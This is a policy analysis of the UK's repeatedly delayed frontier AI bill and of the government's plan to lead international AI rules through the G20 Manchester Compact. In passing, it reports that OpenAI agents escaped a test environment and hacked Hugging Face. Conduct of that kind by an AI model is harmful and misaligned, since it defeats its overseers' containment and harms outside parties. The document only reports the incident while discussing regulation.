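# The UK's unlegislated frontier AI bill and its credibility as a leader on international AI rules

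## Background: what the UK promised at home and what it now proposes abroad

The United Kingdom has no law written specifically for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The Labour Party promised one in 2024, but no government had introduced it by December 2026. In June 2026, Lord Holmes of Richmond was still asking ministers in the House of Lords for their view of the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Hansard, 2026). British governments have meanwhile remained prominent in international talks on AI safety. The current prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, to reach an agreement he calls the Manchester Compact. Can the UK credibly write binding rules for other countries when it has not bound AI developers at home?

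These developers build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests such models, similarly describes them in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) as "the most advanced AI systems". A model that counted as frontier in 2023 is ordinary now, so any law on frontier AI needs a test for which models it covers, such as the computing power used to train them.

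Few companies build these models, and most of them are not British. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), a report on a British plan to work with France, Germany and Canada, described AI as dominated by the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner. British law applies to a foreign company mainly through its offices, staff and customers in Britain. Parliament can therefore attach conditions to selling a model in the UK, but it has much less control over how a company trains that model in California.

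### Rules, powers and treaties

A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce. If a statute required developers to let a government body test each new model before release, a company that refused might face a fine or a court order. A company can drop a voluntary agreement without legal penalty, and British testing of frontier models rests largely on such agreements. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to give AISI access to its latest model before release. No British rule required Anthropic to provide that access.

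Companies often keep voluntary commitments, and a binding rule can achieve very little without a regulator to enforce it, but the difference between the two matters when a company's interests change or something goes wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient after this, or was considering statutory requirements.

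An Act of Parliament can set out statutory requirements itself, in which case both Houses vote on them before they become law. Alternatively, it can give ministers an enabling power to make the detailed rules later through secondary legislation, which Parliament can approve or reject but can hardly ever amend. Using an enabling power is quicker than passing a new Act, which is attractive for a technology that changes every few months, but the power doesn't bind developers until ministers use it.

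When a treaty requires ratification, a state that signs it formally expresses support but is not yet bound by its terms. Under international law, a signatory is still expected not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state agrees to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty. The UK signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in 2024, but that signature alone did not bind it to the convention's terms.

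Even ratifying a treaty does not change UK domestic law. The courts do not let ministers change the law by making a treaty, so Parliament has to legislate to give its terms domestic effect. The government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification, but this scrutiny does not make the treaty part of domestic law. The UK could therefore ratify a strict treaty on frontier AI, and developers would still have no new duties under domestic law. Governments usually get any necessary legislation passed first, to avoid breaching the treaty as soon as it takes effect.

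### AISI and the Bletchley summit

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November at the first global summit on AI safety, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. The Logic reported that nearly 30 governments agreed there to set up a scientific network to monitor the field. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. The institute was originally called the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. Because it is a government research organisation and not a regulator, it has no power to make a company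 hand over a model and can only ask for one.

### The plan of 30 November 2026

Burnham set out his plan to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read out parts of de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI's two directors had sent him the day before. According to the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), the directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence that this is speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted another passage, in which the directors said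 they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham's answer was a call for international agreement on four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), called guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
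3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks. Burnham told the committee that such experts might work inside the companies.
4. AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are aims, and turning them into rules would take a good deal of drafting. To enforce the promise to report incidents quickly, for example, someone would have to define an incident, set a deadline, name the authority that receives the report and fix a penalty for not reporting. The guardrail for AI developers has no deadline or fine yet, but the same government statement describes a domestic bill that includes both. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and water, would require organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those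 that cut corners.

Some of the missing detail may arrive soon. The Prime Minister's Office said that AISI would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026, where the United States hands the presidency to the UK. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report of a Politico analysis, Britain's first task as president will be to win consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, based on the four principles. The process is meant to end at the leaders' summit that Burnham will host in Manchester in November 2027, the target date for the Compact. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until then to act, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) also reported him conceding that governments might need to start on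 safeguards before the summit. However, the plan gives no earlier date for an agreement.

In the domestic half of the announcement, Burnham said he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluation of their models. The government pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. None of these measures places a legal duty on frontier developers. When asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter found no timetable for a bill.

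### Whether the Compact would bind anyone

The Prime Minister's Office did not say on 30 November whether the Manchester Compact would be a treaty, a leaders' declaration or a set of voluntary technical standards. Its legal status is therefore unknown, but there are several reasons to expect a political agreement with no legal force of its own.

One is the forum, because the G20 has no founding treaty and no power to make law. Its leaders issue joint statements by consensus, and a member that ignores one risks embarrassment but not legal action. Its recent AI texts follow this pattern. In September 2026, at a meeting in North Carolina, members produced the similarly named *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026). Companies and research institutions in member countries voluntarily support its accompanying objectives, which the G20 (2026) published. The word "compact" therefore does not indicate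 legal force. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that members also adopted the non-binding Carolina Principles at the same meeting.

The Carolina Principles, which the United States proposed, call on G20 members to regulate AI sector by sector and to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it. All members, including the UK, endorsed them less than three months before Burnham announced his guardrails. The Compact may be compatible with the Principles, since existing institutes such as AISI could do the independent checking. But a Compact that created a new international inspector would contradict them. It would also meet American resistance. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House official's account of Washington's plan to press members not to create new oversight bodies. President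 Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. Because the G20 works by consensus, this opposition strongly constrains what the Compact can contain.

In his speech to the same assembly, hours after Trump's, Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards" and compared the task to the financial crisis of 2008. As Koopman summarised his argument, governments responded to that crisis by agreeing common principles through the G20 and then implementing them in their own countries. Under this model too, any binding force comes from national law rather than the international text.

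A smaller group of willing states could still negotiate a treaty alongside the G20, although eleven months would be very little time to do it. Both a treaty and a political agreement would need a British statute, or an enabling power in one, before they created any new duty for developers in the UK.

### Four questions about credibility

Credibility here means how much reason other states have to believe in what the UK proposes. Splitting this into four questions is helpful because evidence on one is often of little use in answering the others.

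Speeches are weak evidence that a state means what it says, because making them takes little effort or risk. Other states can learn more from steps that an insincere government would avoid, such as accepting duties that annoy powerful companies.

A government may be sincere and still lack the parliamentary time, the legal powers or the regulator to do what it has promised. The missing bill raises doubts about both the UK government's intention and its capacity, and it can be hard to tell from outside which was lacking.

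Standards for frontier AI are technical, so a state that has tested the models is better placed to say which safeguards are workable. The UK's main claim to this expertise is AISI. After the institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that many other countries were extremely interested in learning from its work, according to Reuters. As a British minister, Kendall was not a neutral judge of a British institute, but other governments can check her claim for themselves.

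Britain's influence over other countries depends partly on the answers to the other questions and partly on unrelated factors such as market size, alliances and who holds the chair. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham was pitching Britain as an honest broker. That is a claim to influence, and Britain would not obviously need to pass a law before acting as a broker.

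How much each question matters depends on what the UK is trying to do, and the phrase "write binding rules for others" covers three separate activities. Convening means inviting the parties, setting the agenda and chairing the talks, as the UK did at Bletchley. Drafting means proposing text for others to negotiate, which is the purpose of AISI's standards paper. Being bound means accepting a duty oneself, by ratifying a treaty or passing a law. A state can do any one of these without the other two, but it cannot bind another state without that state's consent.

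Burnham has mostly claimed the role of convener for the UK. He told the Liaison Committee that the UK had no monopoly on wisdom and no unique approach that everyone must adopt. The call for a single set of global standards goes beyond convening to drafting. The UK will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 whatever its domestic law, because the presidency rotates among members. The other members can choose whether to accept a British draft, and it is up to Parliament whether British law binds the developers.

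## How the frontier AI bill was promised and postponed, 2024 to 2026

Ministers' public reasons for delaying the frontier AI bill have changed from year to year, and newspapers have reported others from unnamed sources. The best-known explanation, that Britain held the bill back to please the Trump administration, comes from anonymous Labour figures who spoke to the Guardian in February 2025. Law firms and trade publications then repeated it, which makes it look better supported than it is.

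### The manifesto pledge and the short bill of 2024

Labour made the promise in opposition. During a House of Lords debate on an earlier AI bill, the party's spokesman said that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*, a republished copy of Parliament's official record. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election, quoted by Computer Weekly, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In June, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, told London Tech Week that Labour would require frontier labs to release their safety data. This would give legal force to standards already in a voluntary code, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*.

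The King's Speech, which opens a session of Parliament and lists the bills the government plans to introduce, was vaguer. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. It no longer used the word "binding" or mentioned a handful of companies. The official text gives a bill's title in brackets after other promises (the Employment Rights Bill, for example), but not after the sentence on AI.

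Lawyers had expected a full bill. The law firm Osborne Clarke found only two mentions of AI in the briefing notes and made an informed guess that the draft needed more work or that ministers wanted to consult again. Nine days after the speech, Kyle said the government remained committed to AI legislation, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025).

No minister ever introduced the bill, so the only guide to its contents is what Kyle and reporters said about it. At a Financial Times conference in November 2024, he described two measures, according to Tech Monitor. The bill would make the existing voluntary testing agreements, which Kyle thought were working, legally binding on leading developers. It would also move the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, out of his department and make it an arm's-length body. Computing reported that he had also assured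 technology companies that this would not become a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which unrelated measures are added.

*Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 that they would submit frontier models to governments for safety tests before release. The short bill would have turned that commitment into a legal duty to hand over models for testing. If it had passed, Anthropic might have broken the law in 2026 when it declined to give AISI early access to its latest model. That depends on unpublished details, such as which models the bill covered and whether the duty applied to a model not yet on sale in Britain.

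Even two measures were hard to draft. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* pointed out that experts disagreed on which risks were most pressing, and that nobody knew what future systems would be able to do or how best to evaluate them. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argued that the bill needed an international scope because developers were scattered around the world and their models crossed borders easily. Writing in December 2024, they assumed a bill was coming. They also saw the domestic law as a way to influence international governance, the reverse of the order ministers now prefer.

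The original target was the end of 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). By November Kyle was promising a bill "next year", within the session of Parliament then under way, which ran until spring 2026.

### The Paris summit and the American explanation

At the start of February 2025, the pledge still formally stood. In a written statement on Parallel Parliament, Kyle returned to the manifesto's firm language, promising binding requirements for "the handful of companies" building the most powerful systems. He described "highly targeted legislation" that would build on the commitments companies had made at the Seoul summit and strengthen the institute's role.

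About a week later, on 11 February, the UK declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI. Sixty countries signed it, including France, China and India. The United States did not sign either, and its vice president, JD Vance, had told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. A minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave the same explanation in a letter to a fellow peer that July. Downing Street denied following Washington and said it had based the decision on Britain's national interest.

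This reason is documented, but not everyone found it convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact said the refusal risked undercutting Britain's "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners.

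The declaration was not binding, and British officials signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. A government can reasonably refuse a text for being too weak, but that argument would have been easier to believe if the UK had then produced a stronger text of its own. Instead, its own bill was falling behind schedule within weeks.

Later in February the Guardian reported that ministers would not publish the AI bill before the summer. By Jackson's account, the paper's unnamed Labour sources said the delay was an attempt to please the Trump administration. Lewis Silkin wrote that the bill was now expected in summer 2025 "if at all". Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, had believed the bill was coming soon. Her committee asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the bill's absence was a response to Vance's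 and Elon Musk's criticism of European AI rules. The technology department told the Guardian that it was still refining its proposals and would launch a public consultation "in due course". The reply, as Jackson quoted it, did not address whether the delay was meant to please the Trump administration.

Downing Street's denial concerned the Paris declaration and came before the Guardian's report about the bill, though it is sometimes taken as a response to that report. The claim about the bill is anonymous and has not been directly rebutted. The circumstances fit it fairly well. In January the government had accepted all 50 recommendations of an action plan that treated AI mainly as a source of growth, and in February it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. However, American pressure cannot easily explain why the government missed its first date, the end of 2024, because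 Trump had not yet taken office.

### How copyright made a narrow bill contentious

The dispute over AI and copyright became tied to the frontier AI bill through separate legislation. In December 2024 the government began consulting on whether AI developers could train models on copyrighted work. It indicated that it preferred an exception to copyright law that would let developers use a work unless its owner opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly. Parliament was then considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered the use of data in business and public services. The House of Lords amended it to require developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had trained on. MPs removed the requirement twice, and the Lords sent back a new version.

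On 22 May 2025 Kyle asked the Commons to reject the amendment again. He regretted that the consultation and the data bill had "collided", and accepted that the opt-out would not bring the two sides together as he had hoped. He instead promised "comprehensive" legislation on AI and copyright, with expert working groups to prepare it (transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). *UK's AI copyright fight can be resolved with 'comprehensive' law, minister says* (Hersey, 2025) reported the same promise the next day.

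Several Labour MPs asked about a stopgap. One of them, Polly Billington, wanted the data bill to include reserve powers on transparency, which ministers could use if AI companies misbehaved before the full law was ready. Kyle refused. He argued that the amendment did not say how a minister should use the powers, so his successors might use them in vastly different ways, and that Parliament ought to approve a complete set of measures itself. Another Labour MP, Bayo Alaba, asked when the "promised AI and IP Bill" would arrive. Kyle gave no date and said that he did not control the legislative programme.

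In June the Guardian reported that the AI bill would cover both safety and copyright and would take at least another year. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, which relied on that report, added that the bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which sources expected around May 2026. Kyle publicly promised a comprehensive copyright law, but the plan to merge it with the frontier bill is known mainly from the Guardian's report.

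The merger changed the politics of the bill. The 2024 version concerned a few companies that had already agreed to most of what it would require, and almost no one else stood to lose money from it. Copyright affects every developer that trains on published work and up to 2.5 million creative workers, according to Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, in the May debate. Rights holders wanted disclosure and payment, while many developers wanted the freedom to train. Kyle asked MPs how the legislation would "get through either House" unless the two sectors found a way forward. Rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities do not depend on who gets paid for training data, but in a combined bill they would have to wait until that dispute was settled.

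Ministers had a practical case for combining AI and copyright in one bill. The data bill contained nothing on either, as Kyle pointed out, yet the Lords delayed it for months over both. A short frontier bill in 2025 would have been a more obvious target for the same amendments, and Kyle may no longer have been able to keep copyright out of it.

The data bill became law on 19 June 2025 with very little on AI and copyright beyond a duty on the government to report on the options within nine months, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The government published the report in March 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) noted that ministers had dropped the exception with an opt-out. By May the government had told a Lords committee that it "no longer has a preferred option" on copyright, as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It would not change copyright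 law until it was confident that the reforms would work. The wider bill had therefore lost half its planned content before any draft was published.

### Lord Holmes's bill and the King's Speech of May 2026

The only AI regulation bill before Parliament in these years came from a Conservative opposition peer, Lord Holmes of Richmond. He first introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 as a private member's bill, meaning one from a member who is not a minister. Such bills rarely pass unless the government makes time for them. Labour made its promise to regulate urgently in a debate on this bill, which fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Lord Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, days after the Guardian's first report. According to Lewis Silkin, he complained that the government had sided "with the US and Big Tech". The bill did not become law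 in that session either.

Holmes's bill is separate from the frontier AI bill. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, calls for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused" law, which would apply wherever organisations use AI, such as in hiring or benefits decisions. The frontier bill would have applied to a few developers and not to users of AI. People on both sides call either one "the AI bill", and ministers have sometimes answered a question about one with an argument about the other.

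Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025, and official language became more guarded. In a written answer that December, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan said that existing laws on data protection, competition and equality already applied to AI, and that the government would act where they were not enough (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Asked a month later for the bill's timetable, he replied that the government does not speculate on legislation ahead of future sessions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). His comments on legislation in these answers did not renew the pledge of binding requirements on frontier developers.

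The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, none of which would regulate AI developers. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the omission conspicuous because Labour had repeatedly committed to some kind of new AI legislation. The bill most relevant to the industry, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would temporarily relax rules so that companies could test new products, including AI, in real conditions.

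Three weeks later Lord Holmes used a one-hour debate in the Lords to ask what had happened. Speakers from several parties wanted legislation but disagreed on what it should do, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). Lord Holmes argued for statutory principles across the economy, with an AI responsible officer in each business. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, preferred a short Act that would oblige existing regulators to adopt a set of principles. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, wanted to put AISI on a statutory footing, which was close to one of Kyle's two measures from 2024. He argued that a future government could otherwise close it overnight, and that a permanent institute would show other countries that Britain's commitment would last. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, opposed a new domestic regulator. He thought red tape would favour large companies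 over start-ups and suggested negotiating common rules with the United States through trade agreements.

Two peers asked specifically about the frontier pledge. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, from the government's side, asked why ministers had dropped it for a weaker approach, given that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed that serious risks could arise during development. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not explain the change in her speech. Lord Harper then pointed out that seven minutes remained and invited her to explain it.

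Baroness Lloyd's answer is the fullest explanation any minister gave in Parliament that year. She said the government prefers to regulate AI at the point of use because it is a general-purpose technology and existing regulators understand their own sectors. This answers Lord Holmes, who wants one law for all sectors, but it is a poor reply to Lord Watson. A hospital regulator can check how a hospital uses a model, but it is in no position to examine the model for dangerous capabilities before release, which was the purpose of the 2024 bill. Baroness Lloyd had earlier said that "most" AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, but she did not say what should happen to the rest.

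### The position under Burnham

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, and by late July he had disbanded the technology department, which had been in charge of the bill. Peers pressed the new government to say who would now be responsible for AI strategy and funding (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape or overpower human control. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That answer is weak evidence of its position on the frontier AI bill, since a minister could reject a ban and still favour compulsory testing.

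Narayan, now AI minister and attending Cabinet, went further at the Labour conference that autumn, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owner, which is different from a prohibition.

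Narayan's argument also does not apply to most of what the bill was for, because it concerns training in Britain, and the main frontier developers train their models largely elsewhere and then offer them to British users. Its use of copyright as a reason to have no bill reverses Kyle's position of little more than a year earlier, when copyright was a reason for a bigger one. As technology secretary in 2025, Kyle told MPs that existing copyright law was "not fit for purpose" and that new legislation was needed.

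In October the government tabled a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), but it has still not announced a frontier AI bill or a date for one. On 30 November Burnham prioritised agreement on international principles. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models and warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

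### Changed policy, low priority or deliberate waiting

Deliberate waiting is the explanation closest to what the government now says, and some earlier evidence supports it. In her letter of July 2025, Twycross wrote that AI legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". But when Kyle promised a bill in November 2024 and February 2025, he attached no such condition. Baroness Lloyd didn't mention it either when Lord Harper asked her directly for the reasons in June 2026, though she would have been expected to if ministers had been waiting for an international agreement all along.

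The government's other legislation suggests that the frontier AI bill was a low priority. Labour had a large majority in the Commons throughout. The manifesto sentence that promised binding regulation also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and Parliament has since made that a crime. The Crime and Policing Act, passed in April 2026, added offences for tools that generate such images and gave ministers new powers over AI chatbots, according to Osborne Clarke. In early 2025, the technology department promised a consultation on frontier models "in due course". It had still not begun in June 2026, when Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, asked for its launch date.

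But ministers now argue against the bill, which neglect does not explain. Narayan and Reynolds gave reasons for not legislating, and Reynolds rejected compulsory testing, the core of the 2024 plan. The policy seems to have changed, probably between July 2025, when Twycross still described AI legislation as a clear ambition, and the King's Speech of May 2026. If the Guardian's sources were right, ministers had begun to retreat as early as February 2025 and took more than a year to admit it, but nobody has said so on the record.

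Most likely, difficult drafting and the copyright dispute first delayed the bill, and ministers then decided they could do without it. Waiting for other countries became the main public justification only near the end, though it could still be sincere. Reynolds objected to Britain acting alone, which leaves room for compulsory testing under an international agreement. Whether his government asks for such testing when it drafts the Manchester Compact will be a good check on its intentions.

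## The case for legislating at home first

Two parliamentary committees, a group of charities and several campaigners pressed Burnham's government for an AI law in the autumn of 2026. Most of them focused on how a law would help people in Britain. Some supporters also think it would help Britain abroad. They argue that accepting a burden at home would show that the government is serious, and that a law would let it carry out the agreements it signs, offer other countries a text it has already tried, and avoid the accusation that it asks others to accept rules it avoids itself.

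### Laws for frontier developers

The most detailed recent proposal is *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026. The committee wants an AI safety bill, a regulator separate from AISI and a power to halt models. Seven of its eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, are Labour MPs, so the demand comes largely from the governing party.

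The committee objects that the present system relies on goodwill. Besides the problem of access to models, nobody has the power to act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Ritchie makes the same point in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The committee recommends a remedy for each of ten such gaps. It also suggests a general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which could cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the Act was written.

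According to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs on 13 October about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

The report's title reflects the committee's economic argument that people and businesses will not adopt AI they distrust. The committee thinks recent incidents, such as agents breaking out of test environments, have damaged trust. It cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. If a law helped to secure even part of that gain, Britain would have reason to pass it regardless of how other countries responded.

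The Tony Blair Institute published a more cautious design in September 2024, after consulting industry, academics and civil society. It is close to the short bill Kyle described. Only well-resourced developers of highly capable systems would have duties, mainly to manage and report on risks, and smaller developers would initially be exempt. Government departments and expert bodies would set most of the details on which models the Act covered, how much access testers should get and what form reports should take, and would revise them as the technology changed.

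The institute started from pledges that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit. They promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them and decide in advance what to do if they could not. But the institute advised against copying these pledges into an Act, because some of them would be hard to turn into legal duties. It also opposed making AISI a regulator, because it thought AISI would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. The campaign group ControlAI, by contrast, wants AISI to enforce safety standards for frontier models.

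In its 2024 paper, the institute judged that frontier systems posed only limited risks to national security, not enough to justify restrictive rules. That judgement has dated badly, and a power to halt a model looks much less excessive after the warning from AISI's directors in November 2026.

Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence also targets frontier developers, but for systems they have not yet built. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which has the same title as Sobel's, would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence and create powers to monitor compliance.

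### Laws for AI in general

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, was more concerned with what AI already does to people. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after a year-long inquiry, cites examples such as software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for disciplinary action and scans faces in public places. The committee called for an AI bill that would grade systems by risk and require prior approval for those most likely to harm human rights, with a single new regulator to enforce it. The bill would also give full effect to the Framework Convention, which the UK has signed but not ratified.

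Many of these rules would fall on employers, police forces and public bodies, but some would reach frontier developers. The committee objected that large technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. It therefore wanted designers as well as users to have due diligence duties. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the committee would also prohibit very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. This prohibition would be stricter than anything Kyle described in 2024.

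This prohibition resembles the one in Sobel's bill, and Sobel chairs the committee, so the two calls for a ban are not entirely independent. However, Lord Alton of Liverpool, a crossbench peer, chaired the meeting that agreed the report, and ten members attended.

The government missed its 14 November deadline to reply. Three days later, organisations including Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE and Privacy International wrote to Burnham to complain about the silence and ask for a bill based on human rights. They wanted duties on everyone from developers to users, bans on technologies incompatible with human rights, an independent regulator, ratification of the Framework Convention and no exemptions that would weaken protection. They asked for nothing specific to frontier models, and their examples were of people losing access to housing and welfare, or facing life-changing decisions without proper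 scrutiny.

A frontier bill on its own would probably disappoint them. One witness told the human rights inquiry, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that ministers had described their planned bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. The reverse problem matters for the Manchester Compact, because a law on automated hiring decisions could be excellent and still give other governments very little evidence of whether Britain would make OpenAI hand over a model for testing. The proposals relevant to the claim about credibility are those that bind frontier developers.

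### How a frontier law might help abroad

Britain has been promising a frontier AI law since 2024, so other governments have good reason to discount another promise. An Act would be harder to discount because it would be what political scientists call a costly signal, a step that an insincere government would avoid. Acting alone would show commitment because Britain would be accepting the risk of losing foreign technology, which Reynolds gave as a reason not to do so. An Act is also harder to abandon than a policy, as Lord Tarassenko argued in June when he called for a permanent AISI.

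However, a bill is a strong signal of the government's resolve only if it is hard to pass. A bill that wrote the existing voluntary commitments into law would require little of leading companies that they had not already offered, and the Tony Blair Institute noted that industry supported those commitments. That version would be the easiest to pass and the weakest signal. A power to halt a model would be a much stronger signal, but it is much harder to get past a Cabinet that worries about losing American technology.

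A more practical argument for legislating first is that Britain needs the power to carry out what it agrees to. If the Manchester summit agrees that developers must report serious incidents and let independent experts check their work, Britain could sign, but under the present voluntary system it would still have to rely on companies to cooperate. On 30 November, Byrne asked Burnham whether the frontier labs would go along with the four principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted a lot of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham replied that he had drawn on direct conversations with the leading labs, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was needed, which is encouraging but still leaves compliance dependent on the labs' goodwill.

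If Parliament passed a flexible Act in 2027 that gave ministers enabling powers, they could put the Compact's standards into British law by secondary legislation once other countries had agreed on them, and start setting up a regulator in the meantime. British governments do not always finish this kind of work. The Tony Blair Institute recalled that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier advisory body, was supposed to become independent and never did. A foreign government that knows this history might reasonably want to see the Act before it relies on Britain's signature.

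Supporters of a law also hope that other countries would copy it. Negotiators need definitions and procedures, and a working statute would supply some already tested on real companies. Caputo and colleagues had hoped the 2024 bill would do something like this. Sobel's bill is the most direct attempt so far. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, it is meant as a first step toward international rules, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Figueiredo added that the government, which opposes the ban, is considering narrower measures on national security risks.

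Britain has almost no time to test an AI law before the Manchester summit in November 2027. Ministers could introduce a bill early that year, and it might become law by the autumn, but nobody would yet know whether it worked. Other countries can also borrow from the European Union's AI Act, which the human rights committee considered a useful starting point for British duties. Sobel said in September that no country's approach to AI was fit for purpose. If so, there is room for a better law, but the one Britain offered would be untested.

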